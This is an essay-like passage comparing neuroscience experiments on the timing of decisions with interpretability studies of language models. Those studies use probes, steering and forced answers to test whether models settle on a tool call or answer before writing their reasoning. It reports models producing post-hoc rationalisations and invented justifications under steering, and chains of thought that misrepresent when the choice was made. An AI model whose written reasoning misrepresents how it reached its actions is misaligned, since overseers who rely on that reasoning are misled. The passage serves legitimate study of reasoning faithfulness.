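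The 18 participants whose data the researchers analysed took 2.3 seconds on average to choose when the choice mattered and one second when it didn't. Choices that mattered matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. The researchers found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary choices but could not reliably detect one before the deliberate ones. Over the last second, the voltage fell about seven times as steeply before arbitrary choices as before deliberate ones.

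Showing that a signal is absent is harder than showing that it is weaker. Maoz and colleagues' first analysis of deliberate choices was inconclusive about whether a readiness potential preceded them. When they measured the voltage against a baseline closer to the movement, the data were about three times as likely if there was no readiness potential as if there was one, which is moderate evidence of absence. An analysis of slopes, which doesn't depend on the baseline, gave stronger evidence of absence. But five of the 18 people still had a significant downward slope before deliberate choices, so "absent or strongly reduced" is a fair description.

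The largest follow-up, *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (Pech, Caspar and colleagues, including Maoz, 2025), found the opposite. Fifty people chose between two options by squeezing a grip in the left or right hand. Some choices earned them money, with better choices earning more, while others earned nothing. The researchers expected the readiness potential to be the same or weaker before rewarded choices, but it was stronger. Making the rewarded choices harder, by having people compare the options in two respects instead of one, made no difference.

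Pech and colleagues also list three earlier experiments that found no significant difference. Ceci Verbaarschot and colleagues compared two versions of a game, one in which players tried to free a cartoon whale and one that had no goal. Blignaut and colleagues asked for moral judgements and told some participants, falsely, that courts would use them. Nann and colleagues recorded people's brain activity before a bungee jump and before a jump from one metre.

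| Experiment | Choice with more at stake | Choice with less at stake | People | Readiness potential when more was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maoz and colleagues | Which charity gets the money | A key press that changes nothing | 18 | Absent or much weaker |
| Verbaarschot and colleagues | Moves in a game with a goal | Moves in a game without one | 41, in two groups | No significant difference |
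| Blignaut and colleagues | Judgements supposedly for real trials | Judgements nobody would use | 29 | No significant difference |
| Nann and colleagues | A 192-metre bungee jump | A one-metre jump | 2 | No significant difference |
| Pech and colleagues | Choices that earn money | Choices that earn nothing | 50 | Stronger |

The null result from two bungee jumpers is very weak evidence, and the other two null results also came from small groups. The conflict between the charity study and the reward study is more interesting, and differences between the tasks might explain it. People squeezed harder in the rewarded condition, and Pech and colleagues cite earlier work in which more effort went with a larger readiness potential, so part of the increase could reflect preparation for a stronger squeeze. The grips were also inactive for the first second after the options appeared, so someone who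 decided within half a second had to wait, and the moment at which she squeezed might have been as arbitrary as the timing of a wrist flick. In the charity study, people had their fingers on the keys and were supposed to press as soon as they had decided.

Both explanations are guesses that an experiment could test. Until then, the 2019 result isn't settled, although popular accounts such as Scientific American's *Free Will Is Only an Illusion if You Are, Too* report it without the contrary findings. The outcome matters less than it may seem, because even if the readiness potential disappears before important choices, other brain activity still precedes them and could be just as unconscious. If the readiness potential grows instead, people might just be preparing a movement they care more about.

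### Urges, intentions and decisions

Even if the early activity does produce something half a second before the movement, it might not be a decision. Libet and colleagues used "urge", "intention", "decision" and "wanting" interchangeably for the experience they wanted students to time. Alfred Mele has argued for years that these are different things.

An urge inclines someone to act and can coexist with competing urges. A dieter can have an urge to eat the cake without intending to eat it. An intention settles what a person will do, at least until she reconsiders. Mele treats a decision as the act of forming an intention when the matter is still unsettled. Some intentions don't require a decision, as when someone who unlocks her office every morning usually intends to unlock it without deciding to.

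On these definitions, the start of the readiness potential might mark an urge to flex soon, or just the beginning of whatever will cause such an urge. The intention to flex *now* could arise much later, near W. Mele supports this with reaction times. People who have agreed to press a button at a signal press it a little over 200 milliseconds after the signal. If a movement follows the intention to act now by about that long, then an intention formed 550 milliseconds before Libet's participants moved would have made them move earlier than they did. The comparison is imperfect, because someone waiting for a signal is primed to respond and may act faster than someone waiting for an urge. But it shows that the earlier activity need not be an intention, let alone a decision.

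The distinction applies to longer choices too. After reading B's file, the hiring manager may already lean toward B but still intend to read A's file before she decides. A brain recording that picked up this leaning might predict her choice quite well. The director might also predict it if he knew that she tends to prefer whoever she reads about first, but his prediction wouldn't mean that she had already made the choice.

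### Stopping in time

People can also stop a movement after the build-up has begun. Libet asked participants to prepare to move when the spot reached a certain point on the clock, and then to hold back at the last moment. The voltage built up much as usual but flattened or reversed shortly before the chosen time. Libet took this to show that consciousness could veto an act the brain had started unconsciously. Mele objects that someone who knows from the start that she won't move never intends to move, so she has no intention to veto.

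Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues avoided this problem in 2016 by making the cancellation unpredictable. Their participants played a game against a computer, scoring points by pressing a button with one foot while a light was green. The computer monitored their brain activity and turned the light red when it detected a readiness potential. Participants could usually stop themselves if the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun. If it came later, the foot started to move. Rusconi and Valleriani take the study to show that a readiness potential is necessary for such a movement but doesn't guarantee one.

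Some recent models include a point of no return. In the model Shum and colleagues describe, a rising signal passes one threshold, where the person becomes aware of an intention, and then a second, where the movement becomes unavoidable. If the signal falls before reaching the second threshold, the person doesn't act.

These results rule out the idea that the readiness potential, once started, always leads to movement. But a decision could still have been made by the time it starts, because people can cancel what they have decided, as a firm does when it withdraws a job offer. In the game, a red light prompted people to stop, so the experiment can't show whether they could have stopped for a reason of their own, or whether the impulse to do so would have begun unconsciously.

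### What the participants had already decided

Before the electrodes recorded anything, Libet's students had agreed to take part, listened to the instructions and formed an intention to flex a wrist at some point in each trial. Cheron and Cebolla (2026) point out in *The performance of mind* that this conscious intention came before the readiness potential. In their view, only the awareness of exactly when the movement would start came late.

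If the students weighed anything, they did so when deciding whether to take part, perhaps considering the time it would take and their curiosity about the experiment. A voltage recorded in the last second before one of hundreds of wrist movements can't show whether that weighing affected their decision. They had nothing to weigh when timing each movement, since the instructions discouraged planning and no moment was better than another. They were picking a moment arbitrarily, and random fluctuations in the motor system are as good a way to do that as any. The early activity therefore doesn't show that people fail the weighing test.

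Suppose a manager compares the files of two job candidates, A and B, for twenty minutes, concludes that the job needs B's experience, and reaches for her pen to tick B's name. A readiness potential in the half-second before the tick would relate to the movement of her hand. It would not show whether she had spent the twenty minutes thinking carefully or finding excuses for a choice she had made on page one.

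A recording made *during* the twenty minutes would be more relevant, particularly if it predicted her choice before she had opened A's file. Even then, the activity could be part of the weighing. If people weigh reasons with their brains, their brain activity should predict the outcome increasingly well as they compare the options, just as the half-time score predicts the result of a football match without settling it.

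To tell whether an early signal marks a settled choice or only a leaning, researchers must change the reasons after the signal appears. They could have many managers read B's file first while scanning their brains for the pattern that usually precedes a choice of B. Half of those who showed it would then get a version of A's file with several more years of experience, and half would get the original. If the improvement made no difference to their choices, but did lead more of the managers who hadn't shown the pattern to choose A, the first group had probably already decided. If it changed as many choices in both groups, the signal had predicted the choice without fixing it. None of the wrist, button or charity experiments did this. The test would be easier with a language model whose answer researchers can read from its activations before it has written any reasoning, because they can rerun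 the model from the same point with a different file.

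## Whether a model has decided before it writes its reasoning

A reasoning model that is given a request and a set of tools usually writes a few hundred words before it either calls a tool or replies without one. Esakkiraja and colleagues built their probes to predict, before the model wrote any of those words, whether it would call a tool.

The researchers used two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. In When2Call, the model should call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or admit that it can't help, depending on the request. In BFCL, the tools are either relevant or irrelevant to the request. The researchers recorded activations just before the first reasoning token, at several points during the reasoning and at its end, and trained a separate probe for each point.

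Esakkiraja and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. The earliest probe scored above 0.90 for both models on both sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The probe at the end of the reasoning predicted the model's action almost perfectly, and the earliest probe agreed with it more than 80% of the time. They conclude that reasoning models can encode a choice before they begin to deliberate in text.

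Predictions got worse soon after the reasoning began, reached a low about 5% of the way through, and then recovered. The models may have been wavering, or activations from the middle of a sentence may be less useful for prediction, or both. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that simple probes applied to one token at a time performed near chance on long chains of thought, while probes that combined information from many tokens did well.

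### What a probe's score measures

If we pair each run that ended in a tool call with each run that didn't, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the probe gave the tool-call run a higher score, with ties counting as half. It isn't the share of decisions that the model had already made, and it can be high even if the model hadn't yet made any of them.

Suppose that half of the requests end in a tool call with probability *p* and the other half with probability 1 − *p*, depending on how the reasoning happens to go. The probe can tell which half a request belongs to, but nothing else. It then ranks a pair correctly with probability *p*² and ties with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so

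AUROC = p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p

If *p* is 0.95, the AUROC is 0.95, although the reasoning could still have sent any of these requests the other way.

The probe may also be detecting features of the request. In one example, a user asks the model to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available sets the volume. A reader can guess that the model won't call the tool. The model's activations presumably also encode that no tool fits, and a probe could use this to predict the outcome before the model has decided anything. One check is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text, as *Why2Speak* did. If the probe does no better than the classifier, its accuracy is not evidence that the model has already decided.

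The 80% agreement has a similar problem. The early and late readings differed in up to a fifth of cases, and we can't tell from this figure whether the model changed its decision or the early probe was wrong.

### Pushing a model towards a tool call

Steering should help to show whether what the probe reads has any effect. Esakkiraja and colleagues added or subtracted multiples of *v*, the difference between the average activations for runs with and without a tool call, on 100 new requests for each combination of model, request set and direction. At the greatest strength, the following shares of choices changed:

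| Model | Requests | Tool calls that steering prevented | Tool calls that steering produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance to the network.

Since *v* is the full distance between the two averages, adding it once should carry a typical run from one side to the other. The researchers added at least four times *v* (starting at ten times for GLM on BFCL), and at that strength only 3% to 16% of choices changed. If *v* simply were the decision, a push that strong should have changed many more.

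The timing of the push is a bigger problem. Although *v* came from activations recorded before the reasoning, the researchers added it both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote every later token, including those that began the tool call. This is like testing whether the manager had decided before she started thinking by whispering "choose A" until she signed the form. If she chose A, the whispering clearly had an effect, but nobody could tell when. To isolate the starting state, the researchers would have to add *v* only before the reasoning began.

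When steering produced a tool call, the chain of thought usually contained a bad argument for it. In the "Baby Shark" example, Qwen normally told the user that it couldn't play the song. Under steering, it reasoned that the user might want to use the volume tool, and it set the volume to 100. Two other language models, acting as judges, sorted the steered responses into six types. In 161 runs, steering produced a tool call and both judges chose the same type. In 156 of these, the steered model either invented support for the call or acknowledged a problem with it and dismissed the problem. When steering prevented a call, the model did this in only 4 of 88 runs. More often, it hedged at length or wavered.

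The difference may be due to the task. A model can always find a reason to doubt a tool call, but when no tool fits the request, it can hardly justify calling one without making something up.

Esakkiraja and colleagues describe these arguments as rationalisations, which assumes that the decision came first. But the steering might instead have made the model misread what the user wanted, and that misreading might then have led to the call. The Qwen results give this explanation some support. The strongest push changed 26% to 62% of choices with written reasoning switched on, but only 18% to 29% with it off. If the reasoning only justified a choice already made, switching it off shouldn't have made the model so much harder to steer. However, a model that reasons also writes many more tokens, and the push acts on every one of them, which could also explain the difference.

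### Answers that a model has before it reasons

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports similar experiments on five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. These aren't reasoning models, so the researchers prompted them to think step by step. The models answered yes-or-no questions on four subjects, such as whether a sentence about a soldier speaking into his iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima contains an anachronism. The researchers trained a probe on the activations at the last token before the reasoning.

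They also took answers that the models had got right and replaced the reasoning behind them, either with three dots or with a slightly altered version that pointed to the wrong answer. The ranges cover all five models:

| Subject | AUROC before the reasoning | Answers that changed with dots | Answers that changed with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable behaviour | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
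| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Sports | 0.81 to 0.96 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Logic | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

The anachronism results are the most useful here. The probe predicted the answers almost perfectly, and the models rarely needed their reasoning to reach them. Yet the models abandoned more than half of these answers when given misleading text that supported the opposite answer. So a model can have an answer ready without being committed to it. Because the researchers supplied the text, the results show that reasoning can overturn an early answer, but they don't measure how often a model's own reasoning does.

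The logic results suggest that a probe can also miss an answer. The probe scored poorly on logic, and Cox and colleagues take this as a sign that the models worked out these answers while reasoning. That is plausible for some models, since written reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logic from 65% to 90%. But even on logic, at most a fifth of the correct answers changed when dots replaced the reasoning. The models could evidently get many of these answers right without the written reasoning, although the probe hadn't found them.

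Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than an equally large push in a random direction. Random pushes also changed answers, about half of them at high strengths, which is what guessing would produce once a model can no longer reason. Cox and colleagues then had another model classify the reasoning behind the changed answers. In a random sample of 200, 47 pieces of reasoning stated something false that supported the new answer (one model called Lionel Messi a basketball player), and 40 stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Another 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. On a second pass, the classifier gave the same label about four times in five.

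The 40 cases with true premises bear on whether the model decided before it wrote its reasoning. In one, a model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were. The argument can't have produced that answer, so the push must have changed it some other way. But Cox and colleagues applied the push to every token after the prompt, and they concede that it may have acted directly on the words of the answer. They also doubt that the probe detects anything like "my answer is A". When they translated its direction into words, they tended to get general concepts such as "impossible", which are answers only in the context of a particular question.

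They found that steering had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, even for anachronisms, where the early probe still scored above 0.9. They suspect that reasoning models depend more on the text they generate. If so, their main results would apply less to reasoning models, but the steering method could also explain the small effect. Esakkiraja and colleagues left the same model out of their own steering experiments because its architecture needs a different technique.

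### Easy questions and hard ones

How early an answer appears depends heavily on the question. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted reasoning models after every sentence and made them answer at once. They compared these forced answers with one another, starting with the answer the model gave before any reasoning. The table shows how often it stayed the same throughout:

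| Task | Qwen3-4B | All six models and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one tool from a list | 98% | 87% to 99% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 59% | 50% to 68% |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 54% to 88% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19% | 8% to 31% |

Qwen3-4B would lose about 15 percentage points of accuracy on the multiple-choice questions if it skipped its reasoning, but about 60 on the mathematics. Datta and colleagues report that, averaged over all tasks, its answer changed in only 32% of cases, and it wrote another 760 tokens after the last change. Both averages depend on the mix of tasks, and the model would look much less decided on a set with more mathematics. Models seem to settle earliest on tool use, which Esakkiraja and colleagues studied, although choosing among tools isn't quite the same as deciding whether to use one.

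A model can also give a stable answer without having decided. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, 39% of the forced answers never changed, yet only 5% of the final answers were correct. A model that doesn't know the answer may keep returning to the same guess. Similarly, a person who has to answer halfway through a calculation will give an answer before she has finished.

Boppana and colleagues studied two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the reasoning, they used a probe to predict the final answer, forced the model to answer, and had another model read the reasoning so far and name the answer, if any, that it had reached. On MMLU, a set of questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the other model could name an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science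 questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

The researchers measured the difference in how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so on the hard questions the answer became readable from the text about as fast as from the activations. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the gap was smaller on the hard questions but not negligible. Which questions are hard also depends on the model. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance even on MMLU.

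Two of DeepSeek-R1's answers show the difference. When the model was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe's confidence in the model's answer was over 90% before it began writing. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. When it was asked about a line of Python 3 code, it first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence rose to 90%. At the 38th step the model wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's reading switched to another answer, so it would have been wrong to treat the matter as settled at 90%.

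Boppana and colleagues also counted the steps at which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of the steps in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the rest. According to the abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts, which is too strong for a twofold difference. They also did not reliably come just before or after a shift in the probe's reading. So the words "wait, let me reconsider" are only weak evidence that the outcome is still open.

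### When the written reasoning changes the outcome

Running the same prompt repeatedly shows more directly how much of the decision is still open. Before a model writes anything, the same prompt gives the same activations every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. Runs diverge only because the software draws tokens at random. Suppose the firm gives the model the files on A and B a hundred times, and it recommends B in ninety runs and A in ten. The model's state before the reasoning can't have determined its recommendation, and no probe reading that state could correctly predict more than ninety of the results.

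If the model recommends B all hundred times, that doesn't show it had decided in advance. A careful pupil who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper will get 408 every time, and anyone with a calculator can predict her answer, but she doesn't know it until she has done the working.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied whether models comply with harmful or borderline requests by giving 1,946 requests to four open reasoning models. For each request, a model wrote five chains of thought, and five final responses for each chain. A scoring program rated every response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

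The researchers then compared the spread of scores across all 25 responses to a request with the spread among responses that shared a chain of thought. If one chain of thought always led to refusal and another always to compliance, the standard deviation would be 0.5 overall and zero within each chain. In all four models, fixing the chain of thought reduced the spread for many requests. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the outcome was almost certain once the model had written its reasoning. For other requests, the model refused every time regardless of its chain of thought, so the reasoning's contribution can't be measured this way.

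A complete chain of thought may say outright that the model should refuse, so a refusal after it would be unsurprising. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore looked for the point at which the outcome became fixed. For each of two models, they selected 32 requests whose outcome clearly depended on the chain of thought, cut the reasoning off after each sentence, and had the model finish it ten times from each point. The outcome became more certain gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, but it was often fixed after the first sentence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

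That first sentence could change the outcome without containing a reason. For a request about how to commit identity theft, the average score was 0.98 when the chain of thought began with the model "trying to figure out" how someone might do this, and 0.00 when it began with someone "asking me how" to do it. A second small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs showed broadly the same pattern. The two openings put the model in different roles before it had weighed anything, and it continued accordingly.

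A decision can therefore depend on the chain of thought even if the chain of thought contains no weighing. An early decision shows that the written reasoning came too late to determine the answer, but the model may still have weighed the options while it processed the prompt. The manager, too, can compare A with B as she reads and have her answer by the last page.

### A counterpart to the reported time of intention

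To compare a model with Libet's students, we could match a probe's first successful prediction to the start of the readiness potential, and the tool call or answer to the movement. It's much less clear what would correspond to W, the reported time of intention.

The simplest counterpart to a person's report of deciding is the first sentence in which the model names its choice. Libet's gap would then correspond to the lag that Boppana and colleagues found between when a probe could detect the answer and when a reader could. But Libet asked his students to watch for the wish to move and report when it came, whereas nobody asked DeepSeek-R1 to name its answer as soon as it had one. Developers reward reasoning models mainly for correct answers, so training does little to encourage them to announce an answer early. A model may therefore settle on an answer long before stating it. To make the comparison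 fairer, researchers could tell the model to write a particular word as soon as it has settled on an answer, and then measure how much earlier the probe detects that answer.

Another candidate lies inside the network. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss work by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, who looked in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for internal states that the model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they measured how strongly an activation influences the words the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. They call the resulting set of directions the *J-space*, which accounts for less than 10% of the variation in any layer. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7, although neither number appeared in the text.

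The researchers also replaced what the J-space contained. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage, its answers gave the language as French and the country's currency as the old French one, but it kept writing in Spanish. So the states behind the model's reports can differ from the states that guide its more automatic behaviour, as a model version of Libet's gap would require.

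On this proposal, W would correspond to the point when the chosen option enters the J-space. If a probe could predict a tool call well before then, the model would have something like an early signal that it couldn't yet report. If the option entered the J-space as soon as the probe could predict it, the lag between the probe's prediction and the text would only be a delay in stating something the model could already report. The J-space work and the early-decision experiments used different models, so their results can't be combined to determine which of these happens.

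The J-space is also an imperfect match for W. It captures what a model is disposed to say, whereas W is a person's actual report, made from memory after the movement. Dehaene and Naccache see strong parallels with their own theory of consciousness, on which a person is conscious of information when it becomes available throughout the brain for report, reasoning and control. They also stress that the model has no body and no lasting memory of events, and that brain activity sustains itself in a way that a transformer's largely doesn't. On their theory, the J-space might mark something like conscious access. Someone who rejects the theory could still use the J-space to date when a choice becomes reportable, but not when the model feels anything.

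### What each kind of experiment can do

The early signal in a language model differs from the readiness potential in two other ways. In the accumulator model, random fluctuations produce much of the build-up before a movement, but a language model's state before the reasoning contains no such randomness. A request with a suitable tool also gives the language model a reason to respond one way. In that respect, the language model experiments are closer to deliberation, and to Maoz and colleagues' charity choices, than Libet's wrist-flicking experiment was.

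Experiments on models also allow much more control than experiments on people. Researchers can hold a model's reasoning fixed while everything after it varies, or cut it off at any sentence and generate ten continuations from there. They can also replace the reasoning with someone else's and leave the rest of the model unchanged, which is impossible with a person. They can read every activation in the network, whereas Fried and colleagues had recordings from a few hundred neurons, and they can shift the activations along one direction and compare the effect with that of a random direction.

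The human experiments also have advantages. A person understands the question "When did you first feel the wish to move?" and can answer it, however inaccurately. A clock measures time independently of the brain, but a model's only comparable clock is the text, and 760 tokens don't correspond to any number of milliseconds. People can also stop for reasons that occur to them after the build-up has begun, although the stop-signal game didn't test this. Most importantly, researchers can start with choices that almost everyone would agree people deliberate over, such as which charity gets the money, and study what the brain does beforehand. For models, there is no agreed case of deliberation to compare new cases with.

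### Evidence that the reasoning decided

To show that written reasoning settled a choice, a researcher has to change the reasons in it and see whether the choice changes too. Suppose the model has written "this job needs experience more than qualifications" but hasn't yet named a candidate. The researcher reverses that sentence in some copies of the run to say that the job needs qualifications more than experience. In others, she rewords it without changing its meaning. Then she lets every copy continue. If the reversal leads many more copies to recommend candidate A and the rewording doesn't, the model responded to the content of the reason. If both edits change the recommendation equally often, the recommendation depends on wording, as it did in the identity-theft example. If neither edit changes the recommendation, the sentence probably didn't affect it.

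She should repeat this with many pairs of applicants, including some for which a probe strongly predicts the choice before the reasoning starts. As in the proposed test on managers, if reversing a reason changes the strongly predicted choices as often as the others, the early signal was only a leaning.

Steering could then show whether the starting state affects the choice through the text the model writes or independently of it. The researcher would steer the model towards A while it processes the prompt, and stop before it writes anything. If it now recommends A, she would run it again with the same steering but insert the reasoning from an ordinary run that led to B, leaving out the final recommendation. If the model then recommends B, the steering had worked by changing what the model wrote, and the reasoning determined the choice. If it still recommends A despite the inserted reasons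 for B, the starting state determined the choice.

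## Whether giving a reason changes what the agent does next

A reason that comes too late to settle one choice may still influence the next. Peters thinks that people often live up to the reasons they give, whereas systems that explain automated decisions don't. The best evidence that people do this comes from experiments in which participants defend a choice they never made. If they later choose in line with it, their original preference can't explain why.

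### Faces, gambles and votes

Psychologists believed for decades that choosing something makes people like it more. In the usual experiment, people rate several objects, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The gap between the ratings of the chosen and rejected objects tends to widen. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) explains Keith Chen's objection that this gap could widen without anyone's preferences changing. The first ratings are imprecise, and the choice gives further information about what people already liked. Researchers also tended to drop anyone who chose the object they had rated lower (21% of participants in the original 1956 study), which removed many of the people with weak preferences.

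Swapping the choice avoids the problem, because people end up with the option they turned down. Johansson and colleagues repeated the card trick with faces, then had participants choose from the same pairs again. Participants chose the same face again in 93% of ordinary trials, but in only 56% of trials with a swap. When they later rated the faces one at a time, they tended to prefer the ones they had wrongly been told they chose.

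A figure of 56% is close to chance, so on average the swap roughly cancelled the original preference rather than reversing it. The figure could also come from a mix of people who kept their preference and people who reversed it.

In an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, people thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations whose names a computer had flashed up too briefly to read. The computer had actually shown them nonsense. It then displayed two destinations and marked one as their choice, and they later rated that one more highly. They had given no reasons for it, so believing that one has chosen something can be enough to make one rate it more highly.

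Johansson and colleagues also describe two experiments on more consequential topics. In one, people chose between hypothetical gambles, such as a 45% chance of losing £100 or a certain loss of £50. After seeing a record of their answers with some reversed, they shifted towards the reversed answers when they judged the same gambles again.

The other study took place in the weeks before Sweden's 2010 election. People said which of two coalitions they meant to vote for and answered 12 questions about campaign issues. The researchers secretly altered enough answers to make the total score favour the opposing coalition, asked for explanations of some of the altered answers, and added up the score together with the participants. When participants then stated their voting intention again, 10% had switched coalitions and 22% had gone from supporting a coalition to being undecided. This is better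 evidence for Peters's view than the experiments with faces or gambles, because voting intention was not one of the altered answers. But the study measured intentions stated in the same session, not votes.

### A week later

For people to live up to their reasons, the effect has to last. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) report in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* that an earlier experiment with faces found a change in preference soon after the swap but none a week later. In their own study, they found a longer-lasting effect on political opinions.

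In the first experiment, 140 people at a Swedish university rated their agreement with 12 political proposals, such as returning schools to state control, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then went over four of their answers with an experimenter. Software had moved two of these answers to the other side of the scale, and participants left about half of the altered answers uncorrected. Half of the participants only had to read out their position, while the others also had to explain it. Everyone rated the proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later.

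The table shows how often the new rating was on the opposite side of the scale from the participant's original one:

| Original answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% |

These figures exaggerate the effect of the deception, because people mostly accepted changes to opinions they had been less sure of, and such opinions may be easier to shift. The software chose at random which answers to alter, so the fairest comparison is between all the altered answers and all the unaltered ones. On that comparison, the alteration moved opinions by about 13 points after a few minutes and about 5 after a week.

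Strandberg and colleagues conclude that giving reasons makes the change considerably larger. People who accepted an altered answer and only read it out moved 17 points further towards it than people who had corrected theirs. Among those who also explained the answer, the difference was 26 points. However, people who had to give reasons also corrected more of the alterations (53% against 44%), so the ones they accepted may have involved weaker opinions. Across all the altered answers, having to give reasons added only about 3 points, which could easily be chance. Strandberg and colleagues report the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people, so reasons may well strengthen the effect. But people who gave no reasons also moved a long way, so much of the effect must come from believing they had already taken a position.

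### Bound to a view one never held

Suppose a clerk mistakenly records on the hiring manager's form that she values qualifications above experience. The director asks her why, and she explains that training shows who can learn. Next month she chooses a better-qualified applicant over a more experienced one. Her explanation is now a good guide to her conduct, as Peters would expect, but only because of the clerk's mistake. She rejected the more experienced applicant under a rule that nobody had thought about and chosen.

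The manager may still deliberate about the second appointment. If she compares the applicants' qualifications and that comparison determines whom she hires, she has weighed reasons, even though one of those reasons came from a clerical error.

The experiments support only part of Peters's argument. People did adjust to views they thought they had stated, without colleagues to remind them. But in most of the experiments, people answered the same question again. Someone who lives up to a reason has to apply it to new cases, and only the voting experiment came close to testing that.

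### A model that sees its own answer

Language models can also favor an answer because they gave it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, 2,000 questions such as whether the town of Ban Pa Sak lies at latitude 16.8 or 25.3. They then asked for a final answer, sometimes adding advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. The second request either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The same experiment would not work with people, because they would remember their first answers.

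Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible. When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma changed it 85% of the time if it was hidden and 39% if it was visible. Gemma wasn't simply copying the answer it saw. In a separate test that asked which of two numbers was even, the researchers showed Gemma a wrong answer as its own, and it corrected the answer about three-quarters of the time.

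When the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model, the attachment disappeared. Gemma settled on a different answer 33% of the time with the first answer visible and 31% with it hidden. Another model's answer should have influenced Gemma more than its own, because it was at least some new evidence, whereas Gemma's own answer came from knowledge that it could consult again. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the result to a drive for self-consistency. "Drive" may be too strong a word for a pattern that Gemma could have picked up from text in which people stand by what they have said, but telling Gemma that an answer was its own clearly made a difference.

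Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose an agent thinks its answer has probability p of being right, and an adviser who is right with probability a picks the other option. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the agent's answer is right becomes

p′ = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

This is more than one half whenever p is greater than a. The agent should therefore keep its answer if its confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it needed to be much more confident than that:

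| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence above which an ideal reasoner keeps its answer | Confidence above which Gemma usually kept its answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time on a question with two options provides no information, but Gemma usually changed its answer when such an adviser disagreed, unless it was at least 77% confident. Seeing its own answer made Gemma change it less often. Even after allowing for the boost from seeing the answer, though, opposing advice reduced Gemma's confidence by about twice as much as it should have.

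GPT-4o showed both tendencies, and o1-preview also kept answers it could see, although developers have long since replaced all these models. More importantly, the answers were single letters with no reasons attached. Gemma kept a verdict just because it was its own, and changed it in response to advice that included no argument. An agent answerable to its reasons would keep a verdict as long as the reasons for it were sound, and change it when someone showed that they weren't.

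### An essay about Putin

People who agree to write an essay against their own opinion often move towards the view they defended, mainly when they believe they could have refused. If an employer orders the essay, the order explains why they wrote it, and their opinion usually doesn't change.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o for the same pattern in *Kernels of Selfhood*. They had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or an unrelated one about the normal distribution, then asked it to rate Putin's leadership and told it not to base its answers on the essay. Half of the prompts ordered a particular essay, and the other half told the model that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to the researchers. The main study had 900 conversations, 150 for each combination of essay and instruction.

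GPT-4o gave more favourable ratings after writing favourable essays than after writing hostile ones. The average ratings were 1.76 standard deviations apart when it was told which essay to write and 2.32 apart when it was supposedly free to choose. Lehr and colleagues had another model rate the essays and found that differences in quality didn't explain the extra effect of choice. They conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, though they deny that this implies consciousness.

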